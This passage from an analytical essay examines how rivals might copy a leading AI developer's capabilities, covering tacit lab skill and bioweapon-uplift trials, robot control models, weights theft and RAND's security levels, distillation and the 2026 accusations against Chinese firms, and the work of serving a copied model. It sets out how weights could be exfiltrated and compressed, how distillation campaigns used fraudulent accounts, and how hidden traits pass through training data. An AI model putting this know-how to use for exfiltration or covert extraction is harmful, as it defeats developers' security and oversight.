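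They focused on one task in which participants had to make a choice on paper before starting the handwork. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded, which makes handwork look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, and only some of those were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the group used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

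The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skill. The 29 had already proved more careful or better at using the models than the others, and nobody knows how the rest would have done with the right materials. Even so, much of the failure happened before dexterity mattered. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

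Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They infer that a new trial could find a larger effect. This is reasonable but uncertain, because the earlier models also seemed to offer better advice on paper, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI systems interpret raw experimental data. It doesn't test the lab work that produces the data, and no novices take part.

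One reason for the wait is that such trials are slow and expensive. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, published his account of running it. The work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new leading models while the participants were still in the laboratory. He wants trials like this about twice a year. He also reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. Their forecasts had been far too high for both groups, so part of the surprise was how hard the work is for any beginner.

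### The case that laboratory skill is sayable

Others think that people who rely on tacit knowledge as a safeguard misjudge what it consists of. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that assessments of AI models wrongly treat hands-on skill as a barrier to making biological weapons. They draw on cases of people who did difficult technical work without the usual training, including a Norwegian extremist who made an explosive, and on earlier attempts to write out laboratory procedures in full. From these they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put each item into words. They also report conversations with three models from 2024, and judge the models' guidance on a dangerous procedure to be accurate.

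In Collins's terms, Brent and McKelvey claim that most of this knowledge is relational (unsaid, but possible to put into words), like much of what his laser builders lacked. But they show only that a model can give the guidance, and a beginner still has to act on it. Hong and colleagues tested something close to whether beginners can do that, using newer models, and found little benefit. The two results are compatible if the 2024 and 2025 models were right about many steps and wrong about a few, because one wrong step is enough to stop a long procedure.

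A later version of the argument concerns how long a skill takes to learn rather than whether it is tacit. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues at SecureBio (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They say writers on the subject have wrongly attributed the difficulty of expert judgement to all laboratory work. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual competition in engineering living organisms.

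Degree students have teachers, so those numbers are weak evidence about people working alone. The time estimates are the authors' professional opinion. The trial somewhat supports their ranking, since many beginners learned to grow cells but very few completed the core sequence.

Jia and colleagues are worried about weapons, and think that the simplest route to harm does not require expert judgement. A technological lead is different, because the leader's rivals already employ people with trained hands or can train them within a year. Handwork at this level therefore protects a lead for a short time at most. American bomb designers took five or ten years to learn when to trust their programs. Unlike manual skill, that sort of judgement leaves traces in written work. The skills most completely missing from weights are therefore often the ones that matter least to a lead, though this is surely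 false in some trades, such as fine machining.

### Folding shirts with someone else's arms

Video and recordings of movement can hold more physical skill than text can, and developers have begun training robot control models on such recordings. The model takes in the robot's camera images, the current position of its joints and an instruction such as "fold the shirt". It produces a short run of movements, then repeats this with updated input. People make the training data by steering robot arms through a task by remote control thousands of times. Training then works much as it does on written demonstrations, with movements in place of text.

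*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. The model has about five billion weights, and one of its starting points was a small open-weight language model from Google. The researchers also trained it on clumsy and failed attempts, each labelled with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from one to five, so that they could ask for a fast, clean performance at test time. Some of what they wanted was hard to put into words, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, so a second model supplies pictures of what the scene should look like a few moments later.

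Most of the company's folding data came from light two-armed robots. The researchers then ran the model on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms, for which they had no folding data, and it folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten of the company's best remote operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried to fold shirts with the same arms. They also completed slightly more of the job on average (90.9% against the model's 85.6%). The model adapted its movements to the larger arms instead of replaying recorded ones. On the small robots, the operators had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms the model came straight down from above, which suited those arms better.

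The company ran these tests itself, and the human figure is a low bar in one respect, since operators would improve with practice and anyone can fold a shirt by hand. There is also the old doubt about whether matching a skilled person's output means having the skill. The Decoder's news report *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes another demonstration, in which the model put a sweet potato into an air fryer after a person had talked it through the steps. The training data included a public recording of a different robot arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company presents the demonstration as a new use of things the model had already learned, but concedes that with so much data it can hardly be certain which tasks are new.

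Other groups have had mixed results with the same kind of transfer. *Being-H0.5* (2026), a report on a rival model, describes a robot attempting tasks that had been demonstrated only on other machines. It succeeded at low rates and moved less precisely. For *OmniAct*, Krishna (2026) gave the model a description of each robot's joints and how they connect, then trained it in simulation on a million invented robot bodies. In 2,000 simulated trials with robots and scenes that were not in the training data, it succeeded 63.0% of the time, against 17.8% for π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, and 57.9% for the best alternative. On the kinds of task that Krishna also gave to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, OmniAct scored 64.7% and Astra 41.1%. On a real robot that was new to it, OmniAct succeeded nearly twice as often as the next best method.

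Weights can now, in principle, hold somatic knowledge if somebody records enough of it, and that knowledge can then move to a machine of a different shape. But a success rate of 63% or 80% would get a human worker dismissed, and handling shirts and kitchen gadgets is a long way from the work of a weapons workshop. Recording is also slow and expensive because it happens in real time on real equipment. For now, then, stealing a rival's weights would give a follower far less of the rival's manual skill than of its written work.

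### What only a society can teach

The robot's developers relied on human labellers to decide which folded shirts deserved a five. The labellers were judging what people will accept, as people do when they decide how odd a loaf can be and still be bread. For Collins, this is collective knowledge, which a person gets only by living among the people who share it. He argues that more data would not be enough to give it to a machine, because a society's practices keep changing and are not fully stated anywhere, so a machine that does not take part in social life can only borrow the results from those who do.

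The usual reply is that language models learn from an enormous amount of a society's writing. Chatterji and colleagues add that models also learn from people's ratings and corrections, which they compare to "socialization", Nonaka's word for learning by sharing experience with others. But they concede that a model may absorb every document an organisation has and still miss what its members take for granted, as Giuseppe did with the green milk. This problem is more serious with one organisation's files than with the writing of a whole society, which includes children's books, guides for foreigners, complaints and jokes.

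Collins's standard example, the rules of a language, counts against him here, because language models have learned from text and human feedback to use language fluently, including its politeness and much of its humour. He could answer that the models are still borrowing, since a model would keep writing in the style of the year its data ended until people living in the society produced new text for it. That is true, but an emigrant who has not been home for twenty years also speaks a dated version of his language, and he still knows it. The objection shows that the knowledge needs renewing, at the expense of the model's owner, but not that weights cannot hold it.

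Jia and colleagues count the "communal" knowledge of groups as a separate type, but think that in principle it can be reduced to things individual members could say or do. If so, a model could learn it piece by piece. Collins thinks some of it exists only in how members respond to each other, in which case any record of what each member did would miss it. None of the experiments described here tests either view, because all of them involve people or robots working more or less alone.

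Knowledge that a whole society shares hardly matters for copying, since the leader's rivals either share it too or can hire people who do. A lead depends on what a small group knows, such as the weapons designers' shared sense of which results to distrust. Public text contains very little of this knowledge, so a model can learn it only from the group's own work, including the drafts, the objections and the reasons for abandoning things. A model can learn a good deal from a group that settles these matters in written messages, but almost nothing from one that settles them aloud at a whiteboard.

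## Copying a model by taking its file or training on its answers

A follower can copy the file containing a leader's model weights, which gives it everything the model can do but requires defeating the leader's security. It can also distil the model, which means training a model of its own on the answers the leader's model gives. Distillation transfers only some of the model's abilities, but the follower doesn't have to break in, because the leader already sells those answers to customers.

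### How long a terabyte takes to move

Copying a weights file over a network takes *t* = 8*nb*/*r* seconds, where *n* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bytes that store each one, and *r* is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, a trillion weights stored at one byte each take 800 seconds to copy, or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, a speed many homes have, they take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

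Compression shortens both times. Developers can round each weight to take up less space, usually with a small loss of accuracy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly run models at a half or a quarter of their full size. At half a byte per weight, the trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the copying times fall to about 7 minutes and 11 hours.

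Size alone is therefore weak protection. RAND (2024), in a study of how developers could secure their weights, still counts it as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a few pages of text. Developers can also limit outgoing traffic. If the machines holding the file could send only one megabit a second, a terabyte would take about three months. Very few people need to read the file. Customers and most staff need only the model's answers, which an interface can supply without exposing the weights.

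The architecture, meaning the fixed sequence of operations that uses the weights, is harder to protect. RAND points out that many engineers have to know it and that one of them could leave with it in his head. A thief needs it as well as the weights, although RAND thinks he might infer it from how the weights are arranged. He also needs chips to run the model, but he avoids the cost of training, which by the estimates RAND cites was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

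### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people for the study, including security staff at AI companies, government specialists and experts on insider threats. It then defined five security levels for weights, based on the most serious kind of attack a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attack the developer can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
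| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state hacking organisation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

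Attackers at levels 4 and 5 also have advantages that only a state can provide, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. RAND expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale. Reuters, in a story that Daily Sabah carried, could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions. If the report is right, the two companies have roughly enough security against a criminal gang but cannot count on stopping a state that makes an ordinary effort to break in. That would not mean any state had broken in. A single rating for a whole company is crude, because each RAND level is a long list of measures, and a company may meet most of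 those for one level while missing a few from the level below.

Level 3 includes insiders, and the companies have been spending money to guard against them. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) summarises an earlier Financial Times article. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence services to monitor its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. In a document for investors, Anthropic wrote that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. These precautions suggest that the companies think somebody is trying to steal from them, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone has reached the weights.

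### The leaks on record

By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked and could not be recalled, and of a second, more doubtful case. The clear case was LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, for noncommercial use only. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Within days, hobbyists were running LLaMA on ordinary laptops.

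The doubtful case was a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Meta and Mistral had each given their model's file to outsiders, one of whom passed it on, so neither leak involved breaking into the developer's computers.

No developer has publicly confirmed that a rival stole the weights of a leading model it was keeping to itself. The known thefts involved other material. According to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an automatically written entry in a register of AI incidents, hackers took 450 collections of Mistral's source code and training data in May 2026 and threatened to publish them. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected, and the entry does not mention weights. In 2024 American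 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The secrets concerned chips and the software that runs them.

The short list could mean that theft is rare or that it goes unseen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft, and a company that does find out has reasons to keep quiet. A state could also run a stolen model only for its own purposes without revealing the theft. A company that sold a stolen model to the public would run a greater risk of being caught, because the owner would have a good chance of recognising the original's characteristic mistakes.

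### How distillation works

Ordinary training on text uses the penalty −log *p* for each fragment the model has to predict. In distillation, a second model (the teacher) supplies the right answer, and the model in training (the student) tries to match it. If the developer can see all the teacher's probabilities, the penalty is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for possible fragment *i*, *q*ᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. The penalty is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

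Suppose the teacher is given a list of symptoms and assigns 60% to angina, 30% to acid reflux and 10% to a panic attack. A student that assigns them 80%, 10% and 10% gets a penalty of about 1.05, while a student that matches the teacher gets 0.90, the lowest possible. Training on this single comparison raises the overconfident student's probability for reflux toward 30%.

A follower who buys answers from a rival's model normally sees only the text. If the teacher writes "angina", the penalty is −log *q* for that one word, which is 0.22 for the overconfident student and 0.51 for the accurate one, so this example pushes the student toward overconfidence. But in about three out of ten cases the teacher will write "reflux", where the penalty is 2.30 for the overconfident student and 1.20 for the accurate one. Over many examples, the average penalties come out at the same 1.05 and 0.90 as before.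 Text alone therefore trains the student toward the same probabilities as the full probabilities would, but it takes far more examples, and the follower may never collect enough for rare possibilities.

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google showed how much one model can learn from another's full probabilities. They trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits from a larger model's probabilities, after removing every 3 from the small model's training examples. After one simple adjustment, the small model recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the larger model's estimates of how much each 2 and each 8 resembled one. Nobody had put those resemblances into words, so this was a small transfer of tacit machine knowledge.

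The teacher model can also score several attempts by the student at a task, and training then reinforces the better ones, much as it would with human ratings. Distillation can therefore replace both the demonstrations and the judgements that developers otherwise pay experts for. In Chatterji and colleagues' terms, distillation is machine transfer.

### What transfers well and what doesn't

In March 2023, soon after the LLaMA weights leaked, researchers at Stanford produced an early example of distillation. They spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. They then compared answers from their model, Alpaca, with answers from the OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model's in 89.

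Alpaca was made for the price of a cheap laptop, and its near tie with its teacher probably came from raters mistaking its style for competence. Later in 2023, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley made similar copies of ChatGPT for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters again thought the copies were close to the original, but tests of factual knowledge, coding and mathematics found almost no narrowing of the gap, except on tasks that the training answers had covered heavily. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and raters who did not check the facts judged them more capable than they were.

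Distillation has worked much better for step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its researchers also trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 worked answers, mostly from R1, with no further training. The table shows three of the models' scores on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, a much harder mathematics contest, and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores 25%.

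| Model | Weights | Standard maths | Hard maths contest | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Larger student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student came close to R1 with about a twentieth of its weights. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by trial and error, scoring its answers instead of having it copy R1's. That version reached only 47.0% in the hard contest, against 72.6% for the student, so copying R1 worked better than learning the skill from scratch. The small student kept up on standard problems but fell far behind on science, which requires knowledge as well as reasoning. Its starting model had already been specially trained in mathematics, which helped its score on the standard problems.

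Training on a small number of another model's answers can sometimes improve a model substantially. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight Alibaba model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning that a Google model had written out. The Alibaba model's score in the same hard contest rose from 27% (8 of 30 questions) to 50% (15 of 30). A thousand answers cannot contain much mathematics, so the most likely explanation is that the model already knew the mathematics and learned from the examples to keep working on a problem for longer. The gain depended on what Alibaba had already put into the model's weights.

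A model can pass on a trait through training data in which people cannot see it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. A developer that distils its own models can therefore pass on traits, deliberately or by accident, that a rival would not get by buying the same answers and training its own model on them.

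These experiments fit the general finding, which Brown and colleagues mention in passing, that a model distilled from a teacher's answers alone usually falls well short of the teacher. The size of the gap depends on the ability. Style transfers almost at once, and problem-solving methods transfer well if the student already has the relevant knowledge. Factual knowledge and the handling of rare cases transfer slowly, because they transfer only where the follower thinks to ask. The DeepSeek students also learned from complete chains of reasoning, which the leading American companies usually don't show to customers.

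### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. According to Anthropic, MiniMax sought coding and tool-use abilities, Moonshot sought those as well as data analysis and computer vision, and DeepSeek sought reasoning and also used Claude to grade its own models' work. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and said the traffic breached its terms of service.

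Anthropic also called distillation a normal and legitimate method, which developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) observed that the dispute is partly about where industry-standard practice begins. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. According to Lawfare, Google described one attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, which shows how much these campaigns vary in scale. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had collected answers from OpenAI's models despite its restrictions.

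The American government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", most of them run from China. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described what each had allegedly taken and from which models. The agencies' main claim was that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They put the alleged total at billions of fragments of text since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 American models,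 including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

They were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying only that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, that wording does not allege that Beijing ordered them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

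On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also investigated where those models came from and whether their developers had distilled American ones. The third finding in the full report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

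The House report adds less evidence than its conclusion suggests. The committees drew on the September advisory, so the two documents are not independent. They also received documents and briefings from three American companies that use Chinese models (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor), but these companies had no special knowledge of how the models were trained. The committees held classified briefings too, which outsiders cannot assess.

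### How much progress distillation explains

None of the accusers has published a measurement of what distillation added to a particular Chinese model. Measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, which only the Chinese companies could do. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has evidence of the traffic but infers the effect, and it uses that inference to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign and adds that the gain probably depends on the follower's ability to fit the answers into its own training.

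If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 fragments of text, the three companies collected about 16 billion fragments. Alibaba trained its 2024 Qwen2 models on about 7 trillion, according to Brown and colleagues. The distilled text would be about 0.2% of that, far too little to account for a model's general knowledge of the world.

But developers use much less text in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason, write code and use tools. DeepSeek's 800,000 worked answers were enough to greatly improve smaller models, and Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000. Even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could have noticeably improved a narrow skill. So the agencies' word "core" may be fair for particular abilities, but it is implausible for the models as a whole.

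DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which AI models had no doubt written. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without it. The agencies' allegations also cover later models, about which DeepSeek has said nothing.

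The agencies also object that DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training the model that R1 was built on leaves out the cost of distilled data. It does, but DeepSeek said at the time that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, so it would not have been the model's full cost even without distillation.

The House committees mention another source of progress in their third finding, which is that American companies are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these companies as firms that label data for AI developers. Chinese companies can therefore buy the work of human experts openly, which is how American developers get much of theirs. Skill also moves in the other direction, since Anysphere built its main model on one that Moonshot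 had released. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, some of what Claude learned may have passed through Moonshot's model into an American product.

Critics of the accusers add that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, and that authors and publishers are suing them for it. That may weaken the moral case against distillation, but it doesn't affect how well distillation works. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes Kratsios arguing that as detection improves, companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. He has an obvious reason to want them to think so. But a model that has already learned something from Claude will keep it after Anthropic closes the accounts, and the follower will lose the next round of answers.

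### An exact copy against a partial one

| | Taking the file | Training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the follower gets | Every ability the model has | Some of the abilities the follower asked about |
| Access needed | Once | For as long as the follower wants to keep up |
| Skill needed to make the copy | None in AI research | Enough to train a good model |
| When the leader releases a better model | The copy is out of date | The follower can switch to the new one |

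A copied model file contains skills that nobody has thought to test, including any unwritten expert judgement about rare cases that the model learned in training. Distillation is worst at copying this judgement, so stealing the file would matter most for the kind of expertise that used to protect a lead.

Distillation makes it easier to keep up with new releases than stealing the model file does. Anthropic released a new model while it was still watching MiniMax's distillation campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. A thief would have to break in again for each new model, and the developer might by then have noticed the first theft.

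The follower that distils also has to be good at training models already. Claude's answers are like the papers that Fuchs gave the Soviet designers, which helped them a great deal but only sped up a bomb they could have built anyway. Distilling gives the follower's researchers practice, and it produces a model of a size they chose and understand. A thief who copies the file gets a better model but may not know how to improve it.

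The leader can keep its model's weights where almost nobody can read them, but it cannot withhold the model's answers, because they are its product. The three agencies suggested that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that developers will sometimes suspect the wrong person, and an ordinary customer will then get worse answers without knowing it.

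A follower could also steal a model's file and then train its own models on the stolen model's answers. It would see the probability the stolen model gave every possible next token, not only the text, along with its complete chains of reasoning. The leader couldn't cut off access by closing an account, and the follower could generate as many answers as its chips allowed. Together, these advantages would remove most of the handicaps that have kept distilled models behind their teachers.

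## What it takes to run a copied model

The strength of the argument that a follower short of chips could not run enough copies to matter depends on how many chips each copy needs and how much know-how it takes to use them well. There is a fair amount of evidence on both, because companies that run other developers' open-weight models have faced these problems in public.

### From a file to one working copy

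RAND thought a thief might infer a model's architecture from its weights file, which usually stores the numbers in blocks, each with a size and often a descriptive name. Contributors to an online forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, thought the blocks would reveal much of the layout. The blocks may not show which simple function each layer applies to its results, but only a few are standard, so a thief could try each and keep the one with the best test scores.

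Unpublished inventions would be harder to reconstruct. One contributor guessed that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many such inventions the developer had used. The same contributor noted that outsiders needed considerable effort to get Google's open-weight Gemma models working properly, even with a paper and a faulty program to follow. Others in the discussion expected that anyone able to steal the weights could steal much of the code too. The know-how needed to run a copied model is therefore rare only if the leader's design departs from published ones and the thief did not also get the code.

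The weights then have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. A single H100 can hold gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, according to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025). A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs at least seven H100s, plus memory for the text it is processing.

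Larger models have to run on several chips. Each chip holds some of the weights, and the chips exchange partial results for every fragment of text. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang can do this for the common designs. Moonshot AI ran its full set of checks, released alongside Kimi K2.6, in about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 chips each, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China. Sixteen chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $770 a day, which a criminal gang could afford.

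### Serving many requests at once

Running a model cheaply for thousands of users takes more skill than running one copy. To generate a token (a fragment of text), a chip has to read the weights it needs from memory. Suppose a model takes up 60 gigabytes and uses all its weights for every token, and the chip reads 3 terabytes a second. The chip can read the weights 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. But the chip can use each reading for many users at once, so with a batch of 100 users it could generate up to 5,000 tokens a second in total.

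An operator who handles one request at a time therefore wastes most of the chip's capacity. Large batches are harder to manage, though, because requests start and finish at different times and each conversation takes up more memory as it grows. Processing a long input also delays the output for everyone else. Researchers have published solutions to these problems, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Orca lets requests join or leave the batch after any token, PagedAttention manages the memory that conversations use, and DistServe processes input and generates output on different machines.

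Free software now includes these techniques. What remains scarcer is experience of getting them all to work with a new model on particular hardware.

### What other companies did with the same weights

Open-weight models are a natural experiment in copying, because other companies can run the same file as the developer, and many do. Li and colleagues studied 29 companies that sold access to models in late 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one from DeepSeek. *Born To Be Agentic* reports that other firms quickly offered Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model, after Moonshot released it in July 2025.

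But many of the copies did not work as well as the original at first. The clearest evidence concerns tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to run other software, such as a web search, which fail if the format is wrong. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running a version of Kimi K2 on vLLM and sending it Moonshot's standard set of 4,000 requests. The engineer's copy produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service.

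The weights were fine, but the software around them had small errors. It left out a marker that tells the model to start its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also turned empty messages into stray code in the model's input, and it rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format. After Moonshot's staff and the engineer fixed the main problems, the copy made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 (76%) were valid. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not on offer. Moonshot's service prevents these with a program called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent.

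Moonshot AI then published *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which compares the companies selling its models. In the results from 15 November 2025 for the September version of Kimi K2, five of the twelve outside companies got the format right every time, and two more did so at least 96% of the time. Four scored between 72% and 73%, close to what the free software vLLM and SGLang scored on their own, so those companies had probably added little to it.

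Moonshot also checked whether each copy called a tool on the same requests as its own service did. Repeated runs of the official service matched each other only about 84% of the time, so Moonshot accepted anything above 80%. Ten of the twelve companies passed, while Groq scored 70% and Nebius 51%. Moonshot competes with these companies and has a reason to make them look bad, but it released the test so that they could run it themselves.

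The results for gpt-oss-120B were similar, and they show how quickly companies can correct such faults. Artificial Analysis tested the model on a difficult mathematics contest 32 times at each company that hosted it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores.

| Company | First results | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together and three others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
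| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI, using a heavily compressed version | 36.7% | not listed |

Microsoft's low score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how hard the model should think. Amazon and Google were still behind several much smaller firms two weeks after the model's release. They probably didn't lack talent, since both have enormous engineering staffs, but someone still had to notice the fault and trace it.

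A thief would find this harder in some ways, because the leader wouldn't help him. Moonshot gave the vLLM engineer advice, changed its own files to help, and now lets companies test new models before release. But a thief needs only one working setup, and if the stolen model is already on sale, he can buy answers from the leader and compare them with those from his copy.

Such a comparison can be cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) compared different companies' hosted copies of the same open-weight models. It put 96 questions with one-word answers to 104 copies of 14 models, four times each, for $7.20 in total. A thief with an unreleased model would have no other companies' copies to compare it with.

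### When the developer serves its own model badly

Even the people who built a model can have trouble running it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. On 5 August, one fault began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.

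Meanwhile, a bad setting caused some models to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's models are spread over "tens of chips or more", so finding the most probable tokens requires coordination between chips. A fast, approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. A patch from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed the patch, thinking they had fixed the cause.

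Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic did not finish installing its fixes until mid-September. Its usual tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A thief would have fewer people who knew how the model should behave, and might run a damaged copy for months without realising. But a model that recovers from its mistakes is still useful. Anthropic was also serving millions of people on three families of chips, and a thief using only one would avoid some of that complexity.

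### Catching up with DeepSeek's efficiency

On 1 March 2025, after a week of releasing parts of its code, DeepSeek gave outsiders a target by publishing figures for the service that ran its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours, the service had used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips, to read 608 billion tokens and write 168 billion. Each server read about 73,700 tokens a second or wrote about 14,800. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second.

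The model's design made these speeds possible but difficult to reach. Its 671 billion weights are divided into many groups called experts, and it uses only about 37 billion weights for any one token. If a server holds every expert, each has few tokens to process at a time, and much of the benefit of a large batch disappears. To write output, DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 chips, so that each chip held only a few and kept them busy with requests from thousands of users. This works only if the chips exchange data very quickly and the load stays balanced.

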